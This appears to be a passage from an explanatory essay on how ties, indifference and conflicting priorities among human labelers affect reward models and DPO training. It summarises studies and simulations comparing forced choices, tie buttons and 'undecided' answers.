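Unlike random flips, forced ties shrink small reward gaps by a larger proportion than large ones. If the larger gap is for a factual correction and the smaller one is for a kinder tone, forced ties with ν at 5 make the correction look nine times as valuable as the tone, when it is actually seven times as valuable.

Liu and colleagues propose to undo the shrinkage by putting the same formula into the loss, which requires a guess at ν when the data contain no ties. They also found that a model fitted with ties did better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but language models had labelled those ties because the researchers could find few human datasets that included any. Their best evidence that people face many near-ties is indirect. They used ten reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons, and for many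 pairs the average gap between the two responses' scores was close to zero. In one pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine and both responses only ask what kind the user wants, so it is hard to see what a labeler could prefer. But a gap near zero can also arise when people disagree.

The assumption that people pick at random should be tested separately. In the matching experiment Slovic described, people still favored one of two options they had judged equal. If forced picks are biased in this way, the formula overstates the shrinkage, and a learner may mistake the bias for a full preference.

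Forcing people to choose can also make them look unreliable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a game in which a machine learns what someone wants and can act, do nothing or leave the decision to that person. Someone who has to choose between incomparable options may pick differently each time, and the machine will treat the reversals as mistakes. A machine that is sure of what people want and expects them to make mistakes has less reason to leave decisions to them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the learner should allow for incomplete preferences.

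### Results with ties in the training data

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether ties help or hurt DPO. For translation, they had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and ranked them with an automatic score. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a "tied" pair. For summaries of online posts, they treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each post as tied. They still labelled one member of every tied pair as the winner.

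Adding these tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse in both tasks. It also kept the trained model closer to the starting model, as the theory predicts, because a reward gap of zero leaves the odds between two responses unchanged. Versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models also stayed closer to the starting model when trained with the tied pairs, but without the loss in quality. These ties came from automatic scores, so the experiment shows how to train on near-equal pairs but not how people would use a tie button.

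Later work on other kinds of model doesn't clearly favor one way of handling ties. *RENEW* (2026) trained programs to predict what happens next in simple puzzle games, using preferences from a simulated judge. Dropping ties and counting them as half-wins gave similar results, and the better method varied by game. The judge's ties were exact, unlike human ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the Rao-Kupper model to train a reward model that scores videos, because the ordinary loss often left sizeable gaps between the scores of tied videos. It sets ν to 5, at which the Rao-Kupper model predicts that people will call equally good videos a tie two-thirds of the time.

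*EditReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for edited images, notes that two images tied in overall quality often have opposite strengths. One might follow the instruction better while the other looks better. The paper replaces each such tie with two training examples, one won by each image, and reports smoother training. But if a model gives each image a single reward, two opposite labels have the same effect as a half-win for each image, counted twice. Only a model that scores the two qualities separately can represent the opposite strengths.

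### A person with several priorities

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, keep those strengths separate. They describe a person by several priorities, each with a weight. In any comparison, some priorities may favour A and others B. The model adds up the weighted evidence for each side and then computes

total evidence = evidence for A + evidence for B,

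net evidence = evidence for A − evidence for B.

If the total evidence is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total reaches the threshold but the net evidence is too small a share of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person prefers the side with more evidence. For example, a labeler might give accuracy and kindness a weight of one half each, where the threshold for the total is 0.25 and a preference requires net evidence of at least 25% of the total.

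| Accuracy favours A by | Kindness favours B by | Total | Net | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Prefers A |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.005 | Indifference |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the net evidence, so it treats the last two rows as close calls. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry is the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and each priority can judge a decision on its own. In their examples, someone might be indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but conflicted about whether it hits their mother or 1,000 strangers.

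Conflict here behaves like incomparability, because making A slightly more accurate would not settle the comparison in the second row. Their "indifference" is broader than usual because it covers every case where little is at stake, and a small improvement might not settle those cases either.

They reread 20 interviews from an earlier study to find out whether people experience such states. Each participant had talked through three choices between kidney patients. One had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years, and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20 more. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. The researchers and a language model looked for five signs of indecision: saying that the choice was hard, going back and forth, hedging, self-correction, and discomfort at having to choose.

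They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and signs in at least two of the three choices in 8 interviews, so between 26 and 34 of the 60 choices contained a sign. That is far above the 3% rate of "I don't know" in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, but the two figures measure different things. The signs include phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", and someone who thinks aloud will often weigh both sides before reaching a firm view. The interviews show that these choices were hard, but not that people lacked a preference in half of them.

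### What forced answers do to the learned weights

Flanigan and Si then simulated people to measure how indecision affects learning. Each person had five priorities, one for each feature of a candidate, with randomly drawn weights. A program tried to learn the weights from pairwise comparisons, each time asking whichever of 50 random questions it expected to be most informative. It assumed everyone answered by the Bradley-Terry rule. The simulated people did so when they had a preference, but used another rule when they were indifferent or in conflict.

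The error in the learned weights was 14% to 24% of the maximum possible, depending on the rule. The next table shows how much worse the resulting decisions were, as a share of the maximum possible loss.

| Rule when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that clearly favours one candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

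The average losses are small because a program can get the weights quite wrong and still usually pick the best candidate. Following the most important priority made that priority look 13 percentage points more important on average. Favouring similar candidates did the most damage, because it shifted the weights towards the person's own features. Coin tosses did not shift the weights in this way, but a single decision could still go badly wrong.

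The random weights may have lowered the average losses. Flanigan and Si drew them from a distribution that usually puts most of the weight on one or two of the five priorities. Someone who cares about all five almost equally would be in conflict more often, and so give more of these distorted answers.

### Learning from "undecided"

In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. The table compares three programs when both thresholds are 0.4.

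| Method | Error in the weights after 100 questions, as a share of the maximum | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Use every "undecided" answer | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Force a choice from people who always follow the Bradley-Terry rule | 8% | 1.2% |
| Drop "undecided" answers | 17% | 1.8% |

The program that used every answer needed about 25 questions to bring the error below 2.5% of the maximum. A single "undecided" button worked about as well as separate "conflict" and "indifferent" answers. The program also did well when it had to learn the two thresholds along with the weights. The forced-answer program caught up only at the highest thresholds, when people were undecided about nearly everything.

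An answer of "undecided" can be more informative than a choice. Suppose a labeler cares only about accuracy and kindness, with weights that add up to 1. A is more accurate by 0.5 and B is kinder by 0.5. If the labeler chooses only when the net evidence is at least 25% of the total, choosing A shows that accuracy has a weight of at least 0.625, and choosing B shows that it has a weight of at most 0.375. "Undecided" shows that the weight is between those values, a range of only 0.25. An error-free forced choice would show only whether the weight is above or below 0.5.

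Dropping undecided answers loses information and biases the remaining data. People are undecided mainly about close comparisons, so a program that learns only from decisive answers has too few close comparisons in its data and does not correct for this.

These results come from simulated people, and the simulations favour the "undecided" button. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that they assume people report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. They also say the gains may be smaller when a program does not choose the questions, as in most collections of chatbot comparisons.

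Their model of indifference also helps the program. A simulated person never makes a choice when the total evidence is below the first threshold, so every choice proves that the total is above it, even in versions where the program has to learn the threshold or the shape of the noise. Real labelers would sometimes choose when the total is below the threshold and sometimes decline to choose when it is above. Some of the gain would probably remain, because an answer that signals a close decision is informative in many models, but nobody has measured how much remains with people.

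### Wanting a fair overall pattern

An "undecided" button doesn't help when someone's preference concerns several decisions together. Suppose a program must divide two equally useful goods between two people, Ann and Ben. Someone who cares about equality wants them to get one each. Asked who should get the first good, this person can only reply that Ann should if Ben gets the second, and Ben should if Ann does. The two cases balance exactly, so neither this question nor the same question about the second good reveals anything about the wish for equality.

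Now suppose the person also has a slight wish to favour Ann, who is a relative, and so leans towards her in both questions. A program that fits a separate score to each decision can fit these answers perfectly, and it infers that Ann should get both goods. But if equality has 90% of the weight and family 10%, the person values an even split at 0.95 and giving Ann everything at 0.10, so the program has learned almost the opposite of what the person wants.

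Flanigan and Si prove that more comparisons of this kind cannot solve the problem, because someone who cares only about family would give the same pattern of answers. An answer of "equal" would be just as ambiguous, since people who don't care who gets the goods would give it too. One could instead ask people to compare whole allocations, such as one good each against two for Ann. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate the weights, but they have not tested this, and turning a sentence about fairness into a formula would introduce new errors.

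### The case for forcing a choice

The main worry about an "undecided" button, which Flanigan and Si raise themselves, is that people will use it to avoid thinking. A labeler who is paid the same for every comparison could press "equal" and move on, and one who dislikes ranking kidney patients could press it to avoid doing so. Low rates of use in the laboratory are only partly reassuring, because Nielsen and Rigotti paid people in a way that rewarded reporting any preference they had.

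However, removing the tie button doesn't make lazy labelers read the responses. They can click A just as quickly, which gives the developer a random choice that looks like a real one. The button does harm when people click it in cases where they would otherwise have worked out a preference. It does most harm if the developer then drops the ties, because this removes the close comparisons that show how a person trades one quality against another.

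An "equal" button may also hide slight preferences, since someone who leans towards A might press it when a forced choice would have recorded the lean. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulated a task in which people rank a few options and use cards to show how far apart they are. When the simulated people tied options whose values differed by less than a threshold, one measure of ranking accuracy fell by about a fifth at the highest threshold tested. The loss relative to a forced choice may be smaller, because without ties these people would also have shown how large each difference was, which a forced choice does not reveal.

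The Rao-Kupper model allows a fairer comparison. The best case for forcing is that people who must choose always pick the response that seems better, however slightly. In that case, if two responses have nearly equal rewards, a developer would need about 84 answers with a tie button to estimate the gap as precisely as with 100 forced answers when the threshold parameter ν is 2, and about 108 when ν is 5. A moderate threshold helps because it removes the least reliable picks, and the button gives less information than forcing only when people call more than about 62% of equally good pairs a tie. If forced picks are partly random, the button compares even more favorably with forcing.

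Slight preferences are a good reason to discourage people from pressing "equal" too freely, but a weak reason to remove the button. Forcing a choice is easiest to defend in simple comparisons, where few people are undecided, or when the developer would discard the ties anyway.

A developer can also let labelers choose A, B or "equal", then require those who choose "equal" to name one response. Liu and colleagues describe this procedure in setting up their proof. The second answer takes an extra click but records any slight preference, and the developer won't mistake it for a firm one because the labeler first said "equal". Repeating some of the tied pairs later would show whether these preferences are real. Labelers who choose at random would name the same response again half the time, and those with a slight preference would do so more often.
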